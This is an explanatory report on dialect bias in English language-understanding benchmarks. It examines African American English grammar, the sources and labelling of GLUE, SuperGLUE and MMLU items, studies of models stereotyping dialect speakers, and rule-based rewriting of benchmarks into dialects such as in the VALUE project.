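# Dialect bias in language-understanding benchmarks

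## English dialects, benchmarks and the three claims at issue

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict words from a very large body of text, and can then answer questions or hold a conversation. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Most English benchmarks use the English of schools, publishing and government, but millions of people grow up speaking another dialect of English. For about a decade, researchers have asked whether benchmarks overlook those speakers and whether models serve them worse. The usual label for these concerns, "dialect bias", covers several claims that need different evidence.

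### Dialects have rules

A dialect, or variety, is a form of English with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and usage, shared by a community of speakers. *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (Joshi, Dabre and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the computing research, uses "dialect" broadly, to include national varieties such as Indian or Australian English. Mainstream English is also a dialect, the one that schools, publishers and governments favour.

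Most computing research on English dialects concerns African American English (AAE). Many but not all African Americans speak it, as do some other people. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of speakers above 30 million. However, *What is African American Language?*, from the University of Oregon's Online Resources for African American Language (ORAAL), describes a continuum on which some speakers use many of the variety's features and others only a few, so any count depends on how many features a speaker must use to be included.

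People who don't speak AAE often hear it as mainstream English with mistakes. Newspaper columnists described it that way after December 1996, when the school board of Oakland, California, resolved to recognise the language that many of its Black pupils spoke at home. Within weeks the Linguistic Society of America, in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), called the variety "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". We can check this by looking for sentences that are wrong in AAE, since any slip would count as AAE if it were just careless mainstream English. Four dialect features (regular differences from mainstream English) show what AAE's grammar looks like.

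AAE speakers can leave out the copula, the form of "be" that links a subject to what follows. Green, in *African American English/Predicative noun phrases*, lists both "She a teacher" and "She is a teacher" as grammatical AAE. But speakers do not drop "am". For example, ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns* lists "I coming over" as something an AAE speaker could not say. Pullum (1997), in *Attacks On Ebonics Overlook The Facts Of Language*, adds that speakers keep the copula when it is in the past tense, stressed or at the end of a phrase, as in "Couldn't nobody say what color he is". Mainstream speakers have a similar but milder restriction on contractions. They shorten "he is tall" to "he's tall", but they don't shorten "what color he is" to "what color he's". Russian and Arabic speakers also leave out the present-tense copula under similar conditions. Linguists disagree about some details.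 Pullum holds that a negated copula always stays ("You ain't goin' to no heaven"), while Green lists "She not a teacher".

Habitual "be" marks something that happens repeatedly. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, and a speaker can say it when she isn't singing. APiCS Online's *Survey chapter*, part of an atlas of pidgin and creole languages that also covers AAE, accepts "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" but rejects the same sentence about a single pool, because one pool's location is fixed and doesn't recur from one choir stand to the next.

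The best evidence that habitual "be" has rules may be that people who imitate it can get it wrong. During the Oakland row, William Raspberry, an African American columnist at the Washington Post, wrote a mocking dialogue in which a cab driver asks, "What you be talkin' 'bout, my man?" The driver is asking about what the man is saying right now, so AAE calls for "What you talkin' 'bout". Pullum, in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, finds four errors of this sort in the column's thirty-two words of attempted AAE.

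Negative concord means marking a single negation on several words, as when a speaker in ORAAL's recordings says, "I ain't never had no money no way." Pullum answers the schoolroom objection that two negatives make a positive by arguing that this is a fact about formal logic, and that human languages handle negation in different ways. Italians, for example, say "Non ha telefonato nessuno", literally "not has telephoned nobody", and no one calls them illogical. AAE shares negative concord with Cockney and many other working-class dialects.

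Existential "it" corresponds to mainstream "there". "It's a fly on my back" means "There's a fly on my back", and another ORAAL speaker says, "I heard it's a party up town."

Copula absence and negative concord look unfamiliar to a reader who knows only mainstream English, but the meaning is usually clear. Habitual "be" and existential "it" are easier to misread, because the reader may mistake them for the ordinary "be" or "it" without noticing. Not every AAE sentence contains one of these features. Speakers mix AAE and mainstream forms, sometimes within one conversation, and a shop assistant may switch when a new customer walks in.

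Studies use different names for these dialects, and scholars have reasons for their choices. In a definition collected by ORAAL, the linguist John Rickford keeps "Vernacular" in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) to separate everyday nonstandard speech from the full range of English that African Americans use. ORAAL prefers African American Language (AAL), a deliberately broad term. Other linguists keep "English" because most speakers see themselves as speakers of English. For the variety used as a comparison, computing papers mostly use Standard American English (SAE), while ORAAL uses White Mainstream English (WME). Below, "AAE" stands for all the names in the first group and "mainstream English" for those in the second, except where a study's own distinction matters.

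### What a benchmark score measures

In a language-understanding task, a model reads a text and returns a label or picks an answer, rather than writing text. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), released in 2018, is a set of nine such tasks in English. In one, the model decides whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion; in another, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Within about a year, the best models had beaten the designers' estimate of human performance, and in 2019 much the same team released SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), released in 2020, has roughly 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Leading models now do so well on all three that their scores barely differ, but much of the research on dialect started from these tests.

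In an invented item modeled on GLUE's inference tasks, a model receives the premise "Sue is usually at the grocery store" and the statement "Sue is at the grocery store now". It must choose whether the premise makes the statement true, makes it false, or does neither. The correct answer is neither. The model's accuracy is the share of items it answers correctly. GLUE and SuperGLUE average the results of their tasks into one number. Because every model is tested on the same items and scored by the same rule, developers can rank models by that number, and they quote it when they release a new model.

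In AAE, the premise becomes "Sue be at the grocery store." The correct answer is the same, but a model that treats "be" as a mistake for "is" will answer "true" and get the item wrong. The two versions form a matched pair, meaning the same item in two varieties with the same correct answer. With enough matched pairs, a researcher can calculate the dialect gap, which is the model's score on the mainstream English versions minus its score on the dialect versions, in percentage points. A model that gets 90% of the mainstream items right and 84% of the AAE ones has a gap of 6 points.

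An ordinary benchmark run does not produce this figure. If a test contains no AAE, a model that reads AAE perfectly and one that cannot read it at all may get the same score.

### Three claims

Three claims often appear together in this literature. One is that benchmarks contain little dialect. Joshi and colleagues say that the standard English benchmarks, including the MMLU questions used to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-4, consist mainly of mainstream American English. Anyone with access to the test items could check this without running a model.

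Another claim is that models do worse when the same material is written in another dialect. Joshi and colleagues also make this claim, citing earlier experiments with GLUE, and *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) still finds weaker reasoning on AAE in recent models, including GPT-5.5. Evidence for this claim has to come from running models on matched material.

The remaining claim, the steering claim, is that developers work on what their benchmarks measure, so leaving a dialect out of the benchmarks causes its speakers to end up with worse models. This claim is about the decisions of people and companies, so neither counting how much dialect the tests contain nor measuring a performance gap can establish it.

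These claims are easy to confuse, but thin coverage and a performance gap could each exist without the other. If every benchmark used only mainstream English, models could still handle AAE well, provided they had seen plenty of it in training or their skill with one variety carried over to the other. If benchmarks contained a great deal of AAE, models might still do badly on it, and the benchmarks would then record the failure. The steering claim, in the form "thin coverage causes the gap", requires both thin coverage and a gap. But the underlying mechanism, that test content shapes what developers improve, could operate without either, and with dialect-rich benchmarks it would benefit dialect speakers.

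Another explanation could fit the same facts. Mainstream English may simply dominate the written material that is easily available to people who build tests or train models. Benchmarks would then contain little dialect, and models would do worse on dialect, without either causing the other. Anyone who infers steering from the other two claims has to rule this out.

Under the rival explanation, dialect speakers could lose out at any of several stages in a model's development, whatever the benchmarks contain. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words across an enormous collection of text, the pretraining corpus. A quality filter is a program that selects beforehand which documents stay in that corpus. A tokenizer cuts text into the units that the model processes; in Yang's example, it might cut "buildin'" into three pieces but keep "building" whole. A reward model, which usually learns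 from people's preferences between answers, scores the main model's outputs during later training. These scores push the main model towards some kinds of answer and away from others.

Yang tried to isolate the tokenizer's effect by making nine models read test questions character by character, which bypasses the usual splitting into tokens. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. This is decent evidence that the tokenizer isn't the only cause, since the gap should have closed if it were. But all nine models had been trained with their ordinary tokenizers, and uneven splitting during training could have affected what they learned. Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage. If so, benchmark content is at most one cause among several.

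### Answering worse and judging worse

A dialect gap means that a model answers less well on text in a dialect, while dialect prejudice means that it judges a speaker by the dialect alone. Either can occur without the other. A model could solve every AAE item correctly and still rate the writer as less trustworthy, or it could constantly misread AAE without rating its speakers any lower. Reducing one also does not necessarily reduce the other. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) cites 2024 work by Fleisig and colleagues in which GPT-4 understood dialect text better than its predecessor did but stereotyped the writers more, by 18 percentage points.

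Abdullah and Orji's own experiment is a recent example of research on prejudice. They adapted the matched-guise technique from the 1960s, in which listeners rated what they took to be different speakers saying the same thing. They used 260 sets of sentences, each set expressing one meaning in mainstream English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The AAE sentences came from real tweets. A language model produced the Nigerian versions, and two native speakers checked them. The researchers put each sentence in a prompt about a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate, without mentioning race. For each of ten models, they recorded the probability it assigned to adjectives such as "reliable" or "shady" as descriptions of the writer.

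Averaged over all ten models and three settings, negative adjectives were roughly 17% more probable after AAE than after mainstream English. In the roommate setting, every model gave negative adjectives a higher probability after AAE. Nigerian Pidgin also drew more negative adjectives than mainstream English, while Nigerian Standard English drew fewer.

The effect is impressively consistent across models, but it is small by the usual statistical standard and only modestly exceeds the shifts that appeared when the researchers changed trivial details, such as whether the person likes red or blue. Some of the movement doesn't look like a judgement, since AAE raised the probability of both "dirty" and "clean" in the roommate setting. These results are also word probabilities, and no model in the experiment chose a tenant.

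Still, an ordinary benchmark would miss even a large effect of this kind, since no item tests how the model judges the person who wrote the question. Prejudice and the gap may also have a common cause. Abdullah and Orji report that the varieties whose sentences the models predicted least well also attracted the most negative adjectives, with a correlation of 0.92. However, that correlation rests on only four varieties, one of which, mainstream English, is the baseline and so scores zero by definition.

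## Where benchmark texts and labels come from

*VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a project that used rules to rewrite most of GLUE into AAE, makes the strongest published claim that benchmarks contain little dialect. Its abstract says that GLUE and SuperGLUE "contain only textbook Standard American English". Joshi and colleagues use the weaker "primarily", and *Trans-EnV* (2025), another rewriting project, uses "predominantly". All three papers state this as background to other work, not as a finding.

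A benchmark can exclude a dialect because the source texts lack it, because the people who write and label the items don't use or recognise it, or because the answer key treats it as wrong. We can test part of this explanation because the teams that built these datasets described where they got their sentences.

### Sources of the text

| Test | Benchmark | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|
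| CoLA | GLUE | Example sentences in linguistics books and articles |
| SST-2 | GLUE | Film reviews |
| QQP | GLUE | Questions from the website Quora |
| MNLI | GLUE | Ten genres, including phone calls, conversations, fiction and government documents |
| RTE | GLUE and SuperGLUE | News and Wikipedia |
| BoolQ | SuperGLUE | Google queries, paired with Wikipedia paragraphs |
| CommitmentBank | SuperGLUE | The Wall Street Journal, British fiction and phone calls |
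| ReCoRD | SuperGLUE | News from CNN and the Daily Mail |
| HellaSwag | Separate test | Partly video captions |
| MMLU | Separate test | Exams |

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built none of the nine datasets in *GLUE* from scratch. They say they chose existing datasets that researchers already considered challenging and interesting. For its successor, *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) publicly called for task proposals and received about 30. Their criteria did not include dialect; they wanted tasks with existing public training data, a usable licence, a simple format, automatic scoring and a difficulty that most college-educated English speakers could manage. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) name descriptive video captions as a source of HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a scene, and academic exams as the source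 of MMLU.

Ziems and colleagues are broadly right, since most of this text is edited prose, but their words "American" and "textbook" are less accurate. A fair amount of the material is British, including the Daily Mail articles, the CommitmentBank fiction taken from the British National Corpus, and the Agatha Christie passages in MNLI. "Textbook" is doubtful because AAE speakers in Atlanta, shown GLUE sentences by Ziems and colleagues, reported that some were highly offensive, including mentions of sexual violence. Even CoLA, which comes from academic linguistics, includes "I said that my father, he was tight as a hoot-owl", labeled "acceptable".

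These exceptions do little to represent AAE speakers, since neither an English detective novel nor an offensive sentence is AAE. The word "only" matters most, and Quora is the hardest source to judge on that point. QQP has about 391,000 test questions, more than ten times as many as the rest of GLUE combined, and Quora's users can phrase a question however they like. Some of those questions may well be in AAE, Indian English or another variety, but nobody seems to have checked.

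### Recorded speech in MNLI

The best evidence against "only" is in MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus. Each item is an inference question like the grocery-store example, pairing a premise with a second sentence, the hypothesis. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took the premises from ten genres and gave each genre 2,000 of the 20,000 test items. Two genres are transcribed speech. One draws on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls from 1990 and 1991, and the other on face-to-face conversations in Charlotte, North Carolina, in the early 2000s.

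MNLI's telephone premises depart from textbook English. One begins, "someone else noticed it and i said well i guess that's true", and runs on without punctuation. A standard parsing program recognised only 71% of the telephone premises as complete sentences, against 91% for MNLI as a whole. But fragments and false starts are no sign of another dialect, because they also occur in spontaneous mainstream English. Williams and colleagues describe the English they meant to cover in two ways that don't quite agree. They say the sources are meant to "roughly represent the full range of American English", which would include AAE, but also that the genres approximate the diversity of "modern standard American English", which would exclude it.

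*Spoken Corpora Data, Automatic Speech Recognition, and Bias Against African American Language* (2021) compares Switchboard and three other speech collections with a reference collection of African American speech. Habitual "be" was far rarer in the four collections than in the reference collection, and appeared in far fewer of their transcripts. This is a good reason not to assume that Switchboard's phone calls brought much AAE into MNLI, but the evidence is partial. The comparison covers only one feature, and a conversation can be in AAE without containing a habitual "be". It also covers Switchboard itself, not the lines used in MNLI.

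The Charlotte conversations seem more likely to include African American English (AAE). In *Approaches to Searching for Language and Diversity*, Westman and Davis describe an attempt to capture the range of speech styles in a changing Southern city. The larger archive that holds the conversations includes interviews about African American churches and with recent immigrants. Westman and Davis don't report how many speakers used AAE. A collection with that aim probably includes some, though nobody has shown how much. They did record each participant's ethnicity and place of origin, so a researcher could in principle trace MNLI's face-to-face premises to their speakers and count how many came from each group.

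Even if a model misread every AAE sentence in MNLI's two spoken genres, its GLUE score would barely change unless there were many such sentences. Those genres make up a fifth of MNLI's test items, and MNLI is one of nine equally weighted tasks, so speech accounts for roughly 2% of the score.

SuperGLUE's CommitmentBank also uses Switchboard, and there the whole test set is only 250 items, from three sources.

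### Who writes and labels the items

In MNLI's spoken items, only the premise is speech. Williams and colleagues hired 387 people through a crowdsourcing platform to write the hypotheses. Each writer saw a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The hypotheses tend to be fluent and correctly spelled, and a parsing program classified 98% of them as complete sentences.

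The researchers had no demographic information about these writers, so we can't tell whether any of them spoke AAE. However, an AAE speaker who is paid to write sentences and shown example answers has good reason to switch to mainstream English, so a diverse group of writers would not guarantee a range of dialects in the text.

Labelling can introduce a subtler bias when annotators misread dialect. Four more people labelled each test pair, and a label chosen by at least three of the five people became the correct answer. Suppose the premise "Sue be at the grocery store" had come from Charlotte. If most of the labellers read "be" as a slip for "is", the official answer for "Sue is at the grocery store now" becomes "true" instead of "neither", and a model that understands AAE gets the item wrong. If no label gets three votes, the item is left out of standard scoring, as happened to 1.8% of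 pairs. SuperGLUE filtered CommitmentBank more strictly, using only the items on which more than 80% of annotators agreed. Agreement filters are a sensible way to remove bad items, but they will also remove good items that most annotators don't understand. It is unknown how often dialect sentences in these datasets were mislabelled or removed.

BoolQ shows how a filter that has nothing to do with dialect can still work against it. Its questions are real Google searches. To find yes/no questions, Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) kept queries that began with one of 13 words, such as "is", "are", "do", "does" and "can". One query that passed was "is barq's root beer a pepsi product". If an AAE speaker had left out the copula and typed "barq's root beer a pepsi product", the filter would have removed the query. It would also have removed the same query from a mainstream speaker who dropped the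 "is" to save time, but in AAE the version without "is" is a normal sentence.

Questions with existential "it" would have passed that filter, but an annotator then decided, before seeing any article, whether each question was comprehensible and unambiguous. BoolQ's question "Is there a seat belt law in New Hampshire?" could be "Is it a seat belt law in New Hampshire?" in AAE, and an annotator unfamiliar with existential "it" could easily have rejected that version. The feature had many opportunities to occur, since questions about whether something exists made up 14.5% of a sample that Clark and colleagues sorted by hand. Negative concord had few opportunities because the questions and passages rarely contain a negation.

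BoolQ's passages all come from Wikipedia, so even if AAE questions passed both filters, no item would require a model to read a paragraph of AAE.

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared dataset labels with the judgements of people from different demographic groups, using datasets on social acceptability and hate speech. The labels aligned best with the judgements of Western, White, college-educated and younger people, and worst with those of nonbinary people and non-native English speakers. This makes it more plausible that labels in general reflect a narrow group, but it is weak evidence about GLUE. The study grouped people by demographics, not by dialect, and people's backgrounds probably affect their view of what is rude more than their view of whether one sentence follows from another.

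### CoLA and the grammar of the answer key

In most GLUE tasks, the correct answer depends on what a sentence means, so translating the sentence into another dialect doesn't change the answer. A hostile film review, for example, is still hostile in AAE. But in CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, and the correct answer depends on which dialect is used as the standard.

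Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected 10,657 sentences from 23 linguistics publications and kept the original authors' judgements as labels wherever they could. They removed sentences whose only fault was breaking a rule taught in school, such as the ban on ending a sentence with a preposition, because their standard was the grammar that native speakers pick up naturally. AAE speakers are native speakers too, but their native grammar sometimes leads to different judgements.

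Three sentences from the earlier account of AAE grammar, none of them a CoLA item, show how more skill in AAE could lower a model's score. "She is a teacher" is acceptable in both mainstream English and AAE. "I coming over" is acceptable in neither. "She a teacher" is acceptable in AAE but not in mainstream English. A model that had learned AAE perfectly and judged by its rules would match a mainstream answer key on the first two sentences and lose the point on the third.

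Warstadt and colleagues also wrote small companion tests that are not part of CoLA or GLUE. One of them checks agreement between subject and verb, and it counts "My friend have to go" as unacceptable. The researchers expected that most people could reach perfect accuracy on these tests. But AAE speakers don't have to change the verb to match the subject, as in "She study linguistics", which Ziems and colleagues give as an AAE sentence. An AAE speaker who correctly judged "My friend have to go" to be acceptable in AAE would therefore be marked wrong.

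It is not known how many CoLA labels have this problem. A good place to look would be the sentences with faulty word endings or verb forms, which Warstadt and colleagues estimate make up about 6% of the corpus. Many of these are probably unacceptable in AAE too. One of the paper's examples, "Maryann should leaving", has no obvious AAE reading.

In one check that bears on dialect, Warstadt and colleagues had five linguistics PhD students, all native English speakers, judge 200 of the CoLA sentences. The students' majority verdict contradicted the official label 13% of the time. The researchers attributed about 2 percentage points of this to scanning errors in the source documents, and the other 11 to missing context or to real differences between the students' dialects and that of the linguist who wrote the example. They didn't separate the last two causes, and nothing suggests that AAE in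 particular was involved. But if linguists and linguistics students disagree this often, CoLA's labels are not simply facts about English as a whole.

Ziems and colleagues ran into the same problem when they made AAE versions of GLUE. For seven tasks, AAE speakers either approved a rewritten sentence or supplied their own translation. They built no such set for CoLA. They explain in a footnote that many CoLA sentences are deliberately ungrammatical, and that it isn't clear how to translate ungrammatical mainstream English into ungrammatical AAE.

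A matched pair needs the same correct answer in both varieties, but an acceptability label applies to only one. A translator who turns an unacceptable mainstream sentence into natural AAE has to change the label. Keeping the label would require unacceptable AAE, so the translator would have to invent a new sentence with a new fault instead of translating the original. The project did use a program to rewrite CoLA, but this problem makes scores on that version harder to interpret than scores on the other tasks.

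The Atlanta speakers told the researchers that the word "acceptability" recalled a long history of people calling AAE improper, so the researchers asked instead whether the words and their order "make sense". Anyone building an AAE counterpart to CoLA would have to start from AAE speakers' own judgements and find a question that tests grammar without asking whether the dialect is respectable.

An answer key can also penalise a variety, though less severely than in the extreme case of CoLA, whenever a program compares a model's written answer with a reference answer. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, tested this on DROP, a reading test whose official scoring program checks for an exact match. When they changed only the spelling, date format or time format of answers that had matched the reference, the exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%. The sample was evidently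 small, since the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 36 to 92 points, and the changes involved conventions rather than dialect grammar. The same scoring would also penalise an answer with AAE grammar. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU avoid this problem because the model only has to pick an option.

### Tests in current model releases

Developers have largely moved on from GLUE and SuperGLUE. With their 2025 and 2026 models, they report scores on harder exams, coding problems and long tasks for AI agents, along with rankings based on users' votes. The same questions about sources, people and labels apply to these tests, though there is less research on them.

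Exams probably contain the least dialect of any source of benchmark text. Examiners write in mainstream English and revise their questions to remove anything a candidate might misread. A sentence in African American English is unlikely to appear unless the exam is about language or literature.

The answer key is less of a problem in coding and agent tasks. A coding test typically runs the model's program and checks what it does, regardless of which English the request was in. The requests themselves could include dialect, but they usually come from software projects, technical documentation or professionals who write task descriptions, all of which favour mainstream English. A developer could easily add AAE versions of the requests and keep the existing checks, so these tests suit matched pairs better than CoLA does.

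Rankings from user prompts are the most open format. On sites like Chatbot Arena, which launched in 2023, visitors type any request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. No editor changes the prompts, so AAE speakers can write as they please and judge the answers themselves. Whether they do depends on who visits and whether visitors switch to mainstream English when typing to a machine. An overall ranking also pools everyone's votes, so a model that served AAE speakers badly could still come first if they were a small share of voters. To detect this, the site's operators would have to identify the AAE prompts and rank the models on those separately.

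### What researchers have counted

Nobody appears to have published a count of AAE sentences or grammatical features in GLUE, SuperGLUE, HellaSwag, MMLU or the newer tests. The claim that benchmarks contain only mainstream English therefore rests on what we know about where the text came from. That evidence supports Joshi and colleagues' weaker claim that the benchmarks are "primarily" mainstream English, but it can't show that they contain nothing else, which the spoken material in MNLI makes unlikely.

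The closest thing to a count is an audit by Nayeem and Rafiei, who searched 11 text benchmarks for conventions of spelling, date format, time notation and units of measurement. They recorded whether each match was the American form or another valid form. American forms made up most of the matches in all 11 benchmarks, ranging from 62.4% in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, to 94.4% in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

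The conventions appeared in only about 27% of MMLU items, 38% of HellaSwag items and 45% of BoolQ items. The American majority depends partly on spelling. When spelling is excluded, American forms fall below half in three benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), where they make up 47.3%. All three contain a lot of science or medicine, so metric units may explain much of the lower American share.

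These figures help show whether British or Indian users' conventions appear in the tests, but they are almost useless for measuring how much AAE the tests contain. An AAE speaker in Atlanta writes "color" and measures distance in miles, so this audit could score a benchmark written entirely in AAE as 100% American. Counting dialect would require looking for grammatical features, and the software that does this makes enough mistakes that AAE speakers would have to check its results.

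Nayeem and Rafiei also read the documentation for these 11 benchmarks and for five collections of captioned images. In all 16 cases, the documentation gave some account of where the content came from but didn't specify which users the scores were supposed to represent. This may be a more serious omission than the missing count, because a developer who reads "90% on MMLU" isn't told which users that score applies to.

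The American tilt also appears in pretraining data. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) found American forms more common than British ones in all six pretraining corpora they examined. This fits the rival explanation that test builders and model developers draw on the same supply of text, which is skewed toward American English. GLUE's history also fits, since its designers used existing datasets.

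## Benchmark questions rewritten by grammatical rule

Measuring a dialect gap requires the same test items in two varieties, but existing benchmarks supply only one. The cheapest way to get the other is to have a program rewrite the benchmark, one grammatical rule at a time. This produces thousands of matched pairs and lets the researcher switch a single dialect feature on and off to see whether the model's answer changes, which is very hard to do with natural text. The drawback is that no speaker of the dialect wrote the sentences.

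### One sentence, step by step

An inference item might pair the premise "Sue sold her only camera and never bought another" with the hypothesis "She doesn't have a camera", for which the correct answer is "true". Caleb Ziems, lead author of the two main rewriting projects, uses this hypothesis as an example in Stanford HAI's *Addressing Equity in Natural Language Processing of English Dialects* (2023). The rules of his first project, VALUE, would turn it into AAE using negative concord.

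The program first runs a parser, which labels each word's part of speech and the grammatical links between words. Here the parser marks "n't" as negating "have" and "camera" as the object of "have".

Next, the program checks whether the rule applies. AAE speakers don't extend the negation to definite nouns such as "the camera", so Ziems and colleagues require an indefinite object. The object also can't be a name, a pronoun or a word that is already negative, such as "nothing". "A camera" meets these conditions.

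The program then replaces "a" with "no", and a separate rule for verb endings changes "doesn't" to "don't". The result is "She don't have no camera".

Finally, the program copies the correct answer from the original item. It can do this only because the meaning hasn't changed. An AAE speaker would understand that Sue has no camera. A model that treats the two negatives as a positive will wrongly answer "false".

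Some rules have stricter conditions. For example, before dropping "is" or "are", the program checks that a speaker of mainstream English could contract the verb in that position. This should stop it from turning "what color he is" into "what color he".

The conditions don't prevent every change in meaning. Ziems and colleagues give the example "How I see someone's deleted Instagram account?", which becomes "How I see someone deleted Instagram account?" when the program drops the possessive ending. The new version could mean that somebody deleted an account. The answer copied from the original question may then be incorrect, and the researcher would count the program's error as the model's.

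### GLUE in African American English

VALUE has rules for 11 AAE features, including copula absence, existential "it", negative concord and the missing possessive in "Rolanda bed". It has no rule for habitual "be", although speakers who checked the output noticed places where it belonged, as in "Guatemala be accepting the Pet passport as proof of vaccination". The program also swaps vocabulary and spelling, using 1,988 word pairs, such as "sister" and "sista", that Ziems and colleagues extracted from tweets.

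Three AAE speakers in Atlanta judged the grammatical changes in each of 2,556 sentence pairs. At least two of the three accepted between 91% and 98% of the changes, depending on the feature. All three accepted 85% of the dropped possessives but only 58% of the existential changes. Agreement between the speakers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

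An alpha of 0.26 understates how much the speakers agreed. When people answer "yes" to nearly everything, chance alone would make them agree most of the time, so a few disagreements lower alpha sharply. In early rounds, the speakers also disagreed more about what was socially acceptable to say than about grammar, so Ziems and colleagues worked with them to add a separate scale from "not very cool" to "cool".

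The objections to existential sentences are harder to dismiss. Some concerned spelling, because the program sometimes wrote "dey" where the speakers preferred "dey're". But some speakers held that existential "it" doesn't belong in questions, so "is there a place?" should not become "is it a place?" This objection matters for later studies that used the same rule, because many benchmark items are questions.

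For the MNLI part of the speaker-checked test set, the speakers approved 3,489 of the program's sentences and wrote 930 themselves. For QQP, the Quora questions, they wrote nearly half of the 5,628 items, perhaps because the rules suit questions less well. Most of the checked set is therefore text that speakers accepted but might not have written themselves.

Ziems and colleagues then tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that was small even by the standards of 2022. They trained it on each task in mainstream English and averaged the results of three training runs. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the tasks. QNLI tests whether a model can tell if a sentence answers a question, and RTE is a small inference test. "Joint training" means training on both the mainstream and the rewritten items.

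| Task | Mainstream | AAE grammar only | AAE grammar and vocabulary | Speaker-checked AAE | Gap on full AAE (points) | Gap after joint training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| QNLI | 92.8 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| QQP | 90.9 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| MNLI | 83.6 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| RTE | 66.4 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 67.6 | -1.4 | -0.5 |

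These gaps are small, considering that the program inserts far more dialect features than most writers would use. On SST-2, the film reviews, grammar alone accounts for 1.4 points of the 2.2-point gap, so unfamiliar spellings don't explain all of it. Scores on the speaker-checked items are slightly lower still, but that set is smaller, so the two sets of scores don't cover exactly the same items.

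On RTE, by contrast, the model did better in AAE. Ziems and colleagues attribute this to RTE's small training set, which has only about 2,500 examples against QNLI's 100,000. That is probably right, but it also means that a difference of a point or so can appear for reasons unrelated to dialect.

Joint training more than halved the gap on SST-2, QNLI and MNLI, with almost no loss of accuracy in mainstream English. However, the model may have learned patterns specific to the program rather than AAE, since the same rules produced both the training and test items. Scores on the speaker-checked sentences also rose, from 92.0% to 93.2% on SST-2 and from 82.1% to 83.3% on MNLI, but this is only slight evidence against that concern because most of those sentences also came from the program. Some of the benefit may come from extra training, as joint training also raised the mainstream RTE score from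 66.4% to 68.6%.

### Which features cause errors

A rewriting program is best used to test features one at a time. Ziems and colleagues took MNLI items that RoBERTa had answered correctly, applied a single type of change to the hypothesis, and counted how many answers became wrong. The error counts below are calculated from their percentages and sample sizes.

| Change | Items | New errors | Error rate |
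|---|---|---|---|
| Negative inversion ("Can't nobody hear you") | 11 | 1 | 9.1% |
| Negative concord | 625 | 43 | 6.9% |
| Vocabulary and spelling | 4,902 | 290 | 5.9% |
| Dropped "who" or "that" | 324 | 19 | 5.9% |
| Dropped copula and other auxiliaries | 1,477 | 62 | 4.2% |
| "Been" and "done" | 457 | 14 | 3.1% |
| Verb endings | 1,526 | 44 | 2.9% |

Negative inversion has the highest rate, but that rate comes from a single error in 11 items, which is too few to support any conclusion. The contrast between negative concord and verb endings is more believable because both rates come from hundreds of items. It also makes sense, since a model can ignore a missing "-s" with less risk of error than an extra "no".

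The most common negative concord error was labeling a pair a contradiction when the premise neither proved nor ruled out the hypothesis. In one pair, the premise says that each state is different and that regions within a state can differ too. The hypothesis says that a person can travel between two areas of a state and see no resemblance between them. When the program changed the end of the hypothesis to "not see no resemblance", RoBERTa's answer changed from "neither" to "false".

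Some errors in the table come from bad rewrites rather than from the model. In one item, the program changed "It was the right church" to "It was the rite church". The original is clearly false given the premise "Oh, sorry, wrong church", but the new spelling is misleading here because a rite is a religious ceremony. In another, the program changed "not to perform the analyses covered in section 603" to "not to perform no analyses covered in section 603", although the rule shouldn't apply to a definite phrase like "the analyses". Nobody has worked out how much of each error rate comes from bad rewrites.

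The rates also leave out wrong answers that became right. There were presumably many of these, because vocabulary changes alone turned 290 correct answers wrong, while the whole MNLI gap of 0.8 points is only about 80 answers out of 9,682. The same omission makes some later results look much more alarming than they are.

### From one variety to fifty

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 50 varieties of English. Its rules cover 189 of the 235 grammatical features in the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), for which 87 linguists recorded how common each feature is in each variety. One rule turns "John was scolded by his boss" into a Singaporean passive, "John give his boss scold", by identifying who was scolded and who did the scolding.

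The program always applies features that the atlas lists as obligatory, applies those that are neither pervasive nor rare 60% of the time, and applies rare ones 30% of the time. Users can adjust these rates. But speakers probably use a rare feature in fewer than 30% of the places where they could, so even the default settings produce unusually dense dialect.

Ziems and colleagues recruited 72 people to check the output. For 92 rules with enough examples to assess, a majority approved the output at least 81% of the time, and usually more than 95%. However, the dialects were very unevenly represented. Chicano English had 29 speakers and Indian English had 11, but urban AAE had only one and Singaporean English had none.

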